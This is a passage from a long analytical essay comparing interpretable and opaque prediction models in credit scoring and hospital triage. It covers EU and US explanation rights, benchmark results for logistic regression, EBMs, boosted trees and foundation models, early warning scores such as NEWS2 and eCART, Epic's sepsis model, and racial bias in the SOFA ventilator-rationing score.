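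Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will add a right to an explanation from the deployer of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The right covers decisions that are based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects. The deployer must explain clearly what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes credit scoring of individuals and emergency triage. It does not include content moderation, but a separate EU law requires platforms to give users reasons for removing their posts. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output, which is a weaker requirement than making their logic readable.

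Applicants will have to wait for most of this. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *The National Law Review*, July 2026). Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, people probably can't count on it before December 2027.

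Some lawyers doubt that a legal right to an explanation will help much, even when it applies. *An Uninterpretable Right* calls the explanation rights in the AI Act and the GDPR "reassuring but ultimately misleading", because legal reasoning and machine reasoning differ too deeply. That criticism applies much more to a neural network than to a scorecard.

### American law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must be factors that the scoring system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence"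 as a reason without saying whether the applicant's was too short.

The American duty therefore requires creditors to give true reasons, but they only have to say which factors mattered. An applicant doesn't learn the rule or its justification, so she gets much less than Vredenburgh thinks she is owed. The duty also covers only credit, so it doesn't apply to a patient or to someone whose post a platform has removed.

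In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, said that a lender can't excuse a failure to give specific reasons by saying that its model is too complicated to understand. Bank supervisors have focused on safety. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance telling banks to have informed, independent people challenge their models, examine the theory behind them and compare predictions with results. This is easier with a readable model, but the guidance didn't require one.

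Agencies can revise or withdraw such documents without changing the underlying law, so a lender needs to check which version its supervisor currently applies. The duty to give specific reasons is in the statute and the regulation and doesn't depend on either document. It bars a lender from using a model to refuse credit only if the lender can't find out which factors actually caused the refusal. Some of the explanation tools that FinRegLab tested identified those factors no better than random choice, so a lender that relied on one could send refusal letters that break the law.

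## How large the accuracy gap is in credit scoring

A lender that can give true reasons for its refusals is usually allowed to use an opaque model, so it needs to know how much accuracy it would lose with a readable one. In credit scoring, the loss depends heavily on which readable model it tries. Logistic regression often scores 0.03 to 0.05 lower in AUROC than the best opaque models. Additive models such as the EBM seem to come much closer, but few credit studies include them.

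### Structured data in general

Some of the largest comparisons cover all kinds of tabular data, and loan records are only a small part. In the comparison reported by INSEAD Knowledge, the readable model was less accurate on about 30% of nearly 100 datasets. Billa and colleagues cite a study by Kruschel and others, which focused on additive models, as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

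Billa and colleagues' own comparison is larger, with 216 datasets, but all sixteen of its methods are inspectable, so it doesn't measure the gap. It helps explain, though, why other researchers' estimates of the gap vary so much. On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the seven methods tested had no stable ranking. The researchers also couldn't use a dataset's characteristics, such as its size or how unevenly the outcomes were split, to predict which method would do best. A lender that tries only one inspectable method may well pick one that suits its data poorly and so overestimate the gap.

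*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares readable and opaque models on four collections of datasets. CatBoost, like XGBoost, builds ensembles of boosted trees. TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. Each entry is the average percentage of cases that a model classified correctly.

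| Collection | Datasets | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 76.4 | 84.0 | 84.9 | 87.2 |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 80.6 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| TALENT | 181 | 73.8 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 78.0 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 83.9 |

Logistic regression, a readable model, scores 4 to 9 percentage points below boosted trees. The EBM, also readable, closes about two thirds of that gap on TALENT and roughly nine tenths or more on the other three, but it still scores 1.4 to 5.1 points below the foundation model. The test probably overstates foundation models' advantage, because no model received more than 1,600 training cases and foundation models do especially well with little data.

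Foundation models are also opaque in an unusual way, because they have no weights or trees specific to the lender. The lender gives the network a table of past borrowers with known outcomes, along with the new applicant's data, and the network makes a prediction in one pass without being fitted to the lender's records. Changing the past borrowers in the table can change the prediction.

### Benchmarks on loan data

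For a decade, the usual reference on credit scoring was a 2015 benchmark by Lessmann and colleagues, which compared 41 classifiers on eight retail datasets. Ensembles did best, and *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) puts their advantage at 0.03 to 0.05 AUROC.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, May 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison. It covers 33 methods on 14 credit default datasets of 1,000 to 532,428 borrowers each. TabPFN-3, a foundation model, had the highest average AUROC, at 0.764. It beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 datasets and logistic regression on all of them. But its advantage over CatBoost was often trivial, and the paper's statistical analysis gave a 43% probability that the two are equivalent for practical purposes, defined as a difference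 of at most 0.01.

Baesens and colleagues tested no additive models. The best source for those is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025). Its team examined 1,053 datasets and kept the 51 that they considered realistic prediction tasks. They tried up to 200 settings for most models, and the EBM's developers supplied the range of settings used for it, so the readable model got a fair chance. The table below compares their results on two credit datasets with those from the other two studies.

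| Data | Study | Logistic regression | EBM | Best boosted trees | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, 1,000 people | Erickson and colleagues | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | – |
| Taiwan credit cards, 30,000 people | Erickson and colleagues | – | 0.784 | 0.785 | – |
| Taiwan credit cards, 30,000 people | Kanziga and colleagues | 0.719 | – | 0.775 | – |
| Average of 14 datasets | Baesens and colleagues | 0.715 | – | 0.750 | 0.764 |

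The two Taiwan rows are the most informative. In Kanziga and colleagues' test, logistic regression was 0.056 behind boosted trees, while in Erickson and colleagues' test, the EBM was 0.001 behind. Erickson and colleagues warn that researchers often use different versions of a dataset under the same name, so it would be wrong to compare 0.719 directly with 0.784. But each gap is between two models tested on the same data in a single study. If the two gaps are near typical, most of the accuracy loss that lenders might attribute to readability on these records comes from using an old method.

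German Credit looks less favourable to the EBM, with a gap of 0.009. But that dataset includes only 300 bad risks, so the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.017. Comparing two models on the same people cancels some of this uncertainty, but probably not enough to tell whether the EBM is really worse.

Erickson and colleagues got the EBM scores by averaging the predictions of many EBMs with different settings, so the result isn't a single set of curves that a person can read. A lender that used only one EBM might lose a little accuracy. It would probably lose more with a far simpler scorecard, such as SCHUFA's new twelve-criteria score.

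The 14-dataset average is the least useful row for measuring how much accuracy a lender loses by using a readable model. Baesens and colleagues standardised the numerical inputs to logistic regression but otherwise kept them on their original scale, whereas lenders usually sort each input into bands so that predicted risk can rise over part of its range and fall over another. Banding doesn't guarantee a good result, since the logistic regression that did so badly on the Taiwan data used banded inputs. Where a dataset had more than 99 usable inputs, Baesens and colleagues also merged these into at most 99 composites before fitting the models. A logistic regression on such composites is hard to read, so on those datasets the comparison was between two models a loan officer couldn't follow.

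Results for opaque models vary too. XGBoost averaged 0.725 in the same test, only 0.011 above logistic regression and well below CatBoost. The tests by Blattner and colleagues and by Chi and Birbil found almost no gap. A lender can't safely estimate its own gap from any of these averages, but it can easily test several methods on its own records.

### Small portfolios and rare defaults

Under the theory behind Rudin's default, complex models should have less of an advantage when data are scarce. Baesens and colleagues tested something close to this by shrinking large datasets. In one experiment, they reduced nine datasets to as few as 100 borrowers. In another, they removed defaulters from six datasets until only one borrower in 400 had defaulted.

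| Condition | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 borrowers | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| 15% of borrowers default | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

With 750 borrowers, boosted trees were hardly better than logistic regression, and when defaults were very rare they were slightly worse. This fits the theory. The last row is less certain than it looks because it rests on few defaulters. The Taiwan data, for example, would have had only about 59 left, or about 12 in each of the five test groups.

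Foundation models don't fit the theory so well. TabPFN-3 kept a lead of almost 0.03 over logistic regression in both difficult conditions, presumably because it uses patterns from its earlier training instead of learning everything from a few hundred borrowers. A small lender with a new product used to lose little accuracy by choosing a readable model, but it may now lose more unless a better readable model closes the gap.

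One way to close the gap would be to use a pretrained model to produce a readable one. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes an earlier system, GAMformer, in which a foundation model outputs the curves of an additive model. Nobody can follow how the network arrived at the curves, but the lender can read them and score applicants using only them, so the scoring model would be fully inspectable.

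Miftachov and colleagues' own method is only partly inspectable. It turns the last step of a foundation model into a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, so an applicant could see which borrowers counted most in her score, but an opaque network still determines which borrowers resemble her. On 55 datasets, the method performed about as well as other foundation models. Eisenberg and colleagues fit a separate linear rule for each person, also using a network to select similar cases. Each applicant gets a rule that exactly reproduces her score before its final conversion to a probability, but an overseer has as many rules to review as there are applicants.

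### Forcing risk factors to point one way

Some lenders keep the boosted trees but add a monotonicity constraint, which lets a risk factor push the score in only one direction. If the lender constrains the share of her card limits that an applicant uses, paying down her cards can never raise her predicted risk, provided nothing else on her record changes. Without the constraint, an ensemble might rate 50% use as riskier than 62% for people like her because of a few odd cases in the training data. Boosting programs enforce the constraint as they build each tree by rejecting splits that would break it and limiting the values the tree can assign.

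Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much AUROC falls under monotonicity constraints, using five public datasets and three boosting programs. Koklev compared each constrained model with an unconstrained one that had the same training cases, inputs and range of settings. Koklev constrained an input only where there was a clear economic reason, such as that more missed payments should mean more risk. The paper reports the fall as a percentage relative to the unconstrained model, so a drop from 0.800 to 0.784 is 2%.

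The accuracy gap ranged from about zero to 2.9%. On large datasets, it was typically below 0.2% and often indistinguishable from zero. The largest datasets were Lending Club, with over a million loans and 8 inputs, and Give Me Some Credit, with 150,000 borrowers and 10 inputs. The gap reached 2% to 3% on smaller datasets where the constraints covered many inputs. The two smallest datasets were German Credit and a set of about 10,500 Polish companies with 64 financial ratios.

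The constraint barely reduces accuracy for a big lender, but for a small one it may reduce accuracy more than switching models would. A 2.9% loss from an AUROC of 0.80 is 0.023, more than twice what the EBM lost to boosted trees on German Credit.

A constrained ensemble is also still opaque. The overseer knows which way each constrained input moves the score for every applicant, which is more than most post hoc explanations can guarantee, but she doesn't know how much the input matters or how it combines with the others. In the pneumonia project, a constraint would have stopped the model from treating asthma as protective only if someone had already thought to constrain asthma.

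### People with thin files

Averages can also hide a larger gap for people about whom a lender knows little, whom the industry calls thin-file applicants. Kanziga and colleagues tried to serve them with a hybrid of a scorecard and boosted trees. The scorecard, a logistic regression, first estimates a probability. The trees then predict how far off the scorecard is likely to be, and the hybrid adds part of that correction:

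final probability = scorecard probability + α × predicted error.

The weight α is largest when the scorecard's estimate is near 50%, where it is least certain. On the Taiwan data, the hybrid reached an AUROC of 0.776, practically the same as XGBoost alone.

To study thin files, the researchers used surveys of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. They counted someone as thin-file if she scored low on a combination of education, access to a mobile phone and formal employment. These were the AUROCs on people whom the models hadn't seen:

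| Model | All 4,705 people | 1,559 thin-file people |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.854 | 0.782 |
| Hybrid | 0.869 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost | 0.873 | 0.856 |

The gap between the scorecard and XGBoost was almost four times as wide for thin-file people, at 0.074 against 0.019. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size, because only about 37 of the thin-file people were positive cases and the 95% intervals for the two models overlap substantially. More importantly, the models predicted who had a bank account rather than who would repay a loan, and some people have no account because there is no branch nearby. Kanziga and colleagues chose this outcome because they knew of no public African default data with comparable information on gender, education and location.

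The hybrid also gives some people a more readable decision than others. Kanziga and colleagues add the scorecard's probability to the size of the correction, and call a prediction machine-driven if the scorecard's share of that total is less than 70%. Predictions were machine-driven for 66% of rural people and 48% of urban people. The rate was 68% for people with no more than primary education and 36% for everyone else. Men and women hardly differed.

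Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers define the share. Suppose the trees add three percentage points to two people's predicted probabilities. If the scorecard gave the first person 5%, it supplies 62.5% of her final probability, and her prediction counts as machine-driven. If it gave the second person 80%, it supplies about 96%. Groups with low predicted probabilities will therefore tend to look more dependent on the trees even when the corrections are the same size. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge this. Still, someone whose probability rises from 5% to 8% can't learn why from the scorecard alone.

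The readable model in this study was again a logistic regression, so an EBM might have achieved much of the trees' gain in accuracy. The study is a reason to test any scorecard separately on thin-file applicants before adopting it, but only weak evidence that they need an opaque model.

### What the gap costs, and who pays

The third and last columns apply these differences to the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of whom would default, under the same assumptions. The third column shows how many extra defaulters the readable model approves if each model turns away one in ten good payers. The last column shows how many extra good payers it turns away if each model has to catch half the defaulters.

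| Readable and opaque model | AUROCs | Extra defaulters accepted | Extra good payers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and TabPFN-3, 14 datasets | 0.715 and 0.764 | 79 | about 510 |
| Logistic regression and CatBoost, 14 datasets | 0.715 and 0.750 | 55 | about 370 |
| EBM and boosted trees, German Credit | 0.787 and 0.796 | 18 | about 80 |
| EBM and boosted trees, Taiwan | 0.784 and 0.785 | 2 | about 10 |

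If each default costs the lender €5,000, the second row comes to €275,000 and the last to €10,000. For a lender with 10,000 applicants a year, €10,000 would hardly cover the extra checks on an opaque model. With five million applicants, the same gap, if it is real, would be worth €5 million a year. Large lenders therefore have a much stronger motive to pursue small improvements, and enough data to achieve them.

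A more accurate model can also reduce a bank's regulatory capital, the money it must hold against unexpected losses, if the bank uses its own models to calculate that capital. Under the international Basel rules, the capital required for a consumer loan rises with its estimated default risk, but more slowly as the risk increases. Suppose a bank has €100 million in unsecured consumer loans and expects to lose 45% of any loan that defaults. If its model estimates a 5% default risk for every borrower, the standard formula requires about €5.3 million in capital. If a better model correctly estimates 1% for half of them and 9% for the other half, the requirement falls to about €4.8 million, although the expected number of defaults is the same.

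Alonso and Carbó, two economists at the Bank of Spain, have studied savings of this kind and the costs supervisors face in evaluating a machine-learning model. The bank keeps the saving, but others share the losses if the model is wrong.

A model can also lower the capital a lender must hold by underestimating defaults. TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers best in Baesens and colleagues' test, but it underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, or about 140 unexpected defaults per 10,000 borrowers. Logistic regression was off by less than 0.1 points on average, and CatBoost overestimated the rate by 1.3 points. Banks normally correct such errors by recalibrating the model as a separate step, but they can't tell from AUROC whether recalibration is needed.

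The cost of extra defaults falls mostly on the lender and on borrowers who take on debts they can't repay. Wrongful refusals mainly hurt applicants who would have repaid, and the lender may never discover these mistakes because refused applicants don't get the chance to repay. Lenders' default data cover only people who got credit, so the accuracy gaps above may not hold for the people lenders currently turn away, including many with thin files. A lender could find out by accepting a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and comparing how well the two models predict who repays.

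## How large the accuracy gap is in medical triage

Unlike lenders, hospitals find out what happens to most of the people they assess, but their own treatment changes the outcome, as it did for the asthmatics in the pneumonia project. With that caveat, the gap in the best recent comparisons was about 0.04 in AUROC in emergency departments and 0.06 on hospital wards. Both figures probably overstate the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model, because the readable scores used far fewer inputs than the opaque models.

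### A score that nurses can add up on paper

In an emergency department, a nurse usually triages each patient once, on arrival. On a ward, staff reassess patients every few hours, often with an early warning score, which gives points for abnormal vital signs. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), introduced in 2012, is widely used in Britain's National Health Service. The table applies the 2017 version, NEWS2, to an invented patient, using the chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

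| Measurement | Rule near her value | Patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 0 for 12–20, 2 for 21–24, 3 for 25 or more | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 0 for 96% or more, 1 for 94–95%, 2 for 92–93% | 95% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | 2 if on oxygen | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0 for 111–219, 1 for 101–110, 2 for 91–100 | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse | 0 for 51–90, 1 for 91–110, 2 for 111–130 | 104 | 1 |
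| Consciousness | 3 if not fully alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 0 for 36.1–38.0 °C, 1 for 38.1–39.0 °C | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| Total | | | 6 |

A total score of 5 usually signals moderate risk and 7 high risk. The score also determines how often nurses check the patient. The Royal College of Nursing's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS2) for adults* sets the minimum frequency at every 12 hours for a score of 0 and every 4 to 6 hours for a score of 1 to 4.

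Suppose a nurse then gives her oxygen and her saturation rises to 97%. She loses the point for low saturation but gets two for needing oxygen, so her total rises to 7 even though her reading has improved. The higher score makes sense because she is only doing better with help. Counting oxygen use guards against the kind of mistake that the pneumonia models made with asthma.

### Six scores on the same wards

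*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system between 2019 and 2023. A patient counted as deteriorating if they died on the ward or went from there to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. This happened in 16,693 stays, or 4.6%.

NEWS, NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) were simple sums of points. The other three scores were proprietary. eCART is an ensemble of boosted trees, the Rothman Index comes from a specialist company, and the Epic Deterioration Index comes from Epic, whose record-keeping software covered 48% of American acute-care beds in 2022.

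To compare false alarms fairly, the researchers matched each score to NEWS. They set each score's moderate threshold to catch roughly the same share of readings that preceded a deterioration as a NEWS of 5. They set the high threshold to give the same rate of false alarms per reading as a NEWS of 7. The table counts whole stays, so a false alarm there is a patient who triggered at least one alert and never deteriorated.

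| Score | AUROC | Caught, moderate threshold | False alarms, moderate | Caught, high threshold | False alarms, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART (opaque) | 0.895 | 13,989 | 59,772 | 12,711 | 33,971 |
| NEWS2 (readable) | 0.831 | 13,719 | 93,489 | 10,924 | 39,588 |
| NEWS (readable) | 0.829 | 14,055 | 101,246 | 11,238 | 40,253 |
| Rothman Index (opaque) | 0.828 | 11,805 | 64,482 | 7,927 | 21,109 |
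| Epic Deterioration Index (opaque) | 0.808 | 13,685 | 107,786 | 8,967 | 29,029 |
| MEWS (readable) | 0.757 | 13,792 | 117,780 | 10,828 | 49,719 |

At the moderate threshold, eCART caught 66 fewer deteriorating patients than NEWS but raised about 41,500 fewer false alarms. A nurse using NEWS would get a false alarm for 28 of every 100 patients, compared with 16 using eCART. At the high threshold, eCART caught 1,473 more patients and still raised fewer false alarms. NEWS gave earlier notice at the moderate threshold, though, with a median of 31 hours compared with 22 for eCART.

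The other two proprietary scores did no better than NEWS, a sum of points that staff can work out on paper. At the moderate threshold, Epic's index caught fewer patients than NEWS and raised more false alarms. At the high threshold, its median warning came 1 hour before the patient deteriorated, compared with 8 hours for NEWS. Yale New Haven Health (2024) describes eCART as the only one of the six scores to use advanced machine learning, so the other two may be opaque mainly because their owners keep them secret. Edelson and colleagues knew of no earlier publication that gave either score's full performance at every threshold.

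The finding about Epic's index is less certain than the one about eCART. Epic's index appeared to beat NEWS in two of three earlier studies at other hospitals, though those studies defined deterioration differently. Yale's staff could also see the Epic and Rothman scores during the study, and any patient they rescued because of an alert would count as a false alarm. The researchers calculated eCART and the points scores afterwards, so staff could not act on them. Results were similar at hospitals with and without mobile alerts, which makes a large distortion unlikely. Edelson and Churpek receive royalties from a patent on eCART, but Yale was choosing a system for its own wards, so it had reason to get the comparison right. It switched to eCART in January 2024.

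eCART's lead of 0.064 over NEWS2 doesn't show how much accuracy a hospital gives up by choosing a readable model, because eCART also uses dozens of inputs that NEWS2 lacks. Two of the most heavily weighted are the highest breathing rate and the lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours, and a scorecard could include both. Edelson and colleagues think eCART did better partly because of such inputs and partly because boosted trees handle interactions and missing values well. They didn't test an additive model with the same inputs, which would show how much each reason contributes. If a hospital has to choose now and NEWS2 and eCART are its only options, the difference in false alarms is a strong reason to choose eCART, even though it is opaque.

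Some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct. Pulick, Carey and colleagues, in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, describe a review in which doctors read the notes of 3,995 patients whom eCART had flagged at four other health systems and judged that 2,480 (62%) had deteriorated. In the Yale data, only 19% of the patients flagged at the moderate threshold died on the ward or went to intensive care. The thresholds and hospitals differ, but part of the discrepancy probably comes from patients who got worse and recovered with treatment on the ward.

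### Epic's sepsis model

Epic also sells a model that predicts sepsis. The first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression, which a doctor could have read if Epic had published it. Hundreds of hospitals used it before Andrew Wong and colleagues published an outside test in 2021. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that they found an AUROC of 0.63. The model caught a third of the patients with sepsis, and only about one in eight of those it flagged had the condition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites tests elsewhere with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

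One likely fault was the model's use of antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could raise its estimate after the people it was meant to warn had acted. Anyone reading the formula might have questioned this input, but the formula was secret. The model also had none of the extra accuracy that could have justified using a complex model.

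Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and each hospital can tune it to its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems:

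| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Secret logistic regression | Boosted trees |
| AUROC, lowest and highest site | 0.65 and 0.84 | 0.82 and 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better at every site, and unlike the old one, it still performed fairly well when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. But we can't credit the trees with the whole improvement, because Epic also changed the method and added local tuning. Staff were also responding to the new version's alerts during the test, which could have made the model look more accurate. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers identified sepsis partly by those orders. Sepsis rates didn't change after the switch, which suggests this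 effect was small.

The second version still needs checking at each hospital. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan had to set its alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or send its staff too many alerts. The test also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model isn't reliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

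In *Comparison of early warning scores for sepsis early identification and prediction*, Yu, Shivakumar and colleagues tested simple, readable scores on ward patients. NEWS2 identified sepsis best, with an AUROC of 0.803, but all the scores raised many false alarms. The patients came from a different hospital, so subtracting 0.803 from Epic's figures wouldn't give a meaningful accuracy gap.

### Emergency departments

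The best evidence on emergency triage comes from public records of 441,437 visits to one Boston hospital. *Benchmarking emergency department prediction models with machine learning* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) trained models on 80% of these visits and tested them on the rest. The main target was a critical outcome, meaning the patient died in hospital or went to intensive care within 12 hours.

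Xie and colleagues made their readable model with AutoScore, a program that builds points scores automatically. It ranks the inputs by how much they help a random forest and turns the best ones into a scorecard by the usual method. The analyst adds inputs until the gains in accuracy become small. For critical outcomes, Xie and colleagues stopped at seven inputs.

| Method | Inputs | AUROC, critical outcome | AUROC, admission to hospital |
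|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS | 6 | 0.634 | 0.581 |
| Nurse's triage level | 1 | 0.804 | 0.711 |
| AutoScore | 7 or 10 | 0.846 | 0.793 |
| Logistic regression | 64 | 0.864 | 0.806 |
| Boosted trees | 64 | 0.880 | 0.819 |
| Neural network | 64 | 0.883 | 0.822 |

AutoScore trailed the neural network by 0.037 on critical outcomes and 0.029 on admissions. Logistic regression halved the gap on critical outcomes, but its 64 weights take much longer to read than AutoScore's seven lines. More complexity didn't reliably improve accuracy. A neural network that also received patients' diagnosis codes from the previous five years reached only 0.848 on critical outcomes, barely better than AutoScore.

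The 88,287 test visits included 5,126 with a critical outcome. At the thresholds that Xie and colleagues chose, AutoScore caught 80.4% of these patients and the boosted trees caught 80.9%, a difference of about 25 people. But AutoScore wrongly flagged 27.2% of everyone else, compared with 21.0% for the trees, or roughly 5,200 extra false alarms. In a crowded department, the wrongly flagged patients would compete for attention with people who need it more. Whether a readable rule is worth the extra false alarms depends on how many spare staff the department has.

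NEWS performed very poorly here, but part of the score was missing because the records didn't include patients' level of consciousness. Using NEWS as the readable option would have given an accuracy gap of 0.25, almost seven times the gap for a readable score fitted to the hospital's own data.

Two Asian studies also report large advantages for machine learning, but they compare it with triage levels assigned by staff. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* reports that a neural network in Taiwan scored 0.918, against 0.857 for the national five-level scale, though the network had the assigned level as one of its inputs. *Prediction of Critical Care Outcome for Adult Patients Presenting to Emergency Department* reports that boosted trees and a neural network in Korea scored between 0.833 and 0.861, against 0.796 for the national scale. These results support giving triage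 nurses a model but don't justify choosing an opaque one.

The worry that triage models will rank patients with kidney stones low also looks realistic in the Boston data. Patients with critical outcomes rated their pain at 3.1 on average, against 4.2 for all patients, so a model trained to predict those outcomes could learn to move people in severe pain down the queue. On a scorecard, this would appear as a line deducting points for pain, and a nurse would surely object.

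### Language models

Language models can read a nurse's free-text notes, which a points score can't. Researchers have tested them widely on diagnosis, but success there doesn't show that they can do triage. Someone making a diagnosis can order tests to find out what is wrong, while a triage nurse has a few minutes to decide who can't safely wait, often without a diagnosis.

In an early test, researchers gave a language model the records of 10,000 pairs of emergency visits and asked it to pick the more urgent patient in each pair. HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024) reports that it performed about as well as a doctor reviewing the notes. The researchers spread the pairs evenly over the ten possible combinations of the five triage levels, so only one pair in ten compared level 2 with level 3. Most of the work of triage is telling those two levels apart,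 and in Boston they included 87% of patients.

More recent work is closer to practice. Wong and Wong (2026) used the Chinese model DeepSeek to build a triage aid that retrieves relevant material before answering. Its triage pattern looked better than the nurses' initial one when judged by what later happened to patients. They recommend it as a second opinion that flags cases where it disagrees with the nurse, and want trials at several hospitals before drawing conclusions about patients' outcomes. Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) point out that most evaluations have used simulated or curated cases. Their study used real emergency records and examined reproducibility as well as accuracy. Reproducibility matters because a language model can give the same patient different triage levels on different runs, whereas two nurses who enter the same measurements in NEWS2 must get the same total.

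Studies of this kind often score the model by whether it agrees with the triage level a nurse assigned, so even a perfect score shows only that the model matches the nurses. In the Boston data, a model that copied the nurses perfectly would have predicted critical outcomes with an AUROC of 0.804, well below the seven-line scorecard's. The comparison is a little unfair to nurses, because their levels also reflect how many tests and treatments a patient will need. Still, a hospital can't say what it gains from a language model until the model beats a fitted scorecard at predicting patients' outcomes.

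Bias is another concern, and *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) examines it alongside the models' abilities. A hospital can test for bias without understanding the network by submitting the same case twice and changing only the patient's race or sex. This test doesn't reveal the cause, and the explanation a language model writes for its answer may not reflect how it reached that answer.

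### Rationing ventilators

American states have plans for allocating ventilators and intensive-care beds when there aren't enough for everyone, and most rank patients by their Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. The score gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, for a total of up to 24. Patients with low totals go first, on the assumption that they are the most likely to survive.

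A single point can change a patient's priority group. One widely copied plan from Pennsylvania puts patients with total scores of 0 to 5 in the first group and those with 6 to 8 in the second. The kidney score depends mainly on creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and rises from 0 to 1 when creatinine reaches 1.2 milligrams per decilitre. A patient with 5 points from her other organs is therefore in the first group if her creatinine is 1.1 and in the second if it is 1.2. Black patients have higher creatinine on average than white patients with equally healthy kidneys.

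In 2021, Ashana and colleagues found that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*, an account by one of the researchers, reports a rough simulation in which 81% of the Black patients whom the score put in lower-priority groups belonged in the highest-priority group. They made up 9% of all Black patients.

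*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) found the same bias in 111,885 intensive-care stays at 118 hospitals. In Pennsylvania's first group, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of white patients. Equalising the odds of death among those eligible for treatment required raising the cut-offs for Black patients by two points. In a severe shortage, that would move 2,601 of Black patients' 16,688 stays (15.6%) into the group that gets treatment.

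SOFA's inventors published it in 1996, so anyone could read it. Doctors who knew about creatinine had reason to suspect the kidney line, but they couldn't tell from the scoring chart whether the total was biased, because errors in different lines might cancel out. The platelet line did partly offset the kidney line. At the same kidney score, Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than white patients, but at the same platelet score their odds were 9% higher. Comparing median totals wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since the median was 4 in both groups. Researchers had to compare scores with deaths, which they could also have done with a secret model if they had its outputs.

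Readability helped more once they had found the bias. Miller and colleagues could test the six lines separately and trace part of the problem to the kidneys. It also let people see what the score leaves out, most obviously age. In Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, the researchers studied 7,660 patients on life support, most of whom had COVID-19. At the ten hospitals they used for validation, SOFA predicted death with an AUROC of 0.54, and the three priority groups in New York's plan scored 0.51, practically a coin toss. Adding age raised the figure to 0.62. Their formula is

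0.26 × (age − 18) + SOFA.

The new formula gives 11.1 for a 30-year-old with a SOFA of 8 and 17.8 for a 75-year-old with a SOFA of 3. New York's plan would treat the older patient first, while the new formula would put the younger one first. Among patients under 40, SOFA alone predicted that 13% would die, but 5% did. Among those over 80, it predicted that 14% would die, but 31% did.

The new score is still weak, but it is more accurate than the old one and just as easy to inspect. Including age does require a contestable value judgement. Many states removed age from their plans after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights, and an older patient could reasonably call the formula discriminatory, though she could see that each decade counts for 2.6 points. Adding age also did little to reduce racial bias at the validation hospitals. SOFA alone predicted that 13.6% of Black patients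 would die and the new formula predicted 13.4%, but 12.0% died.

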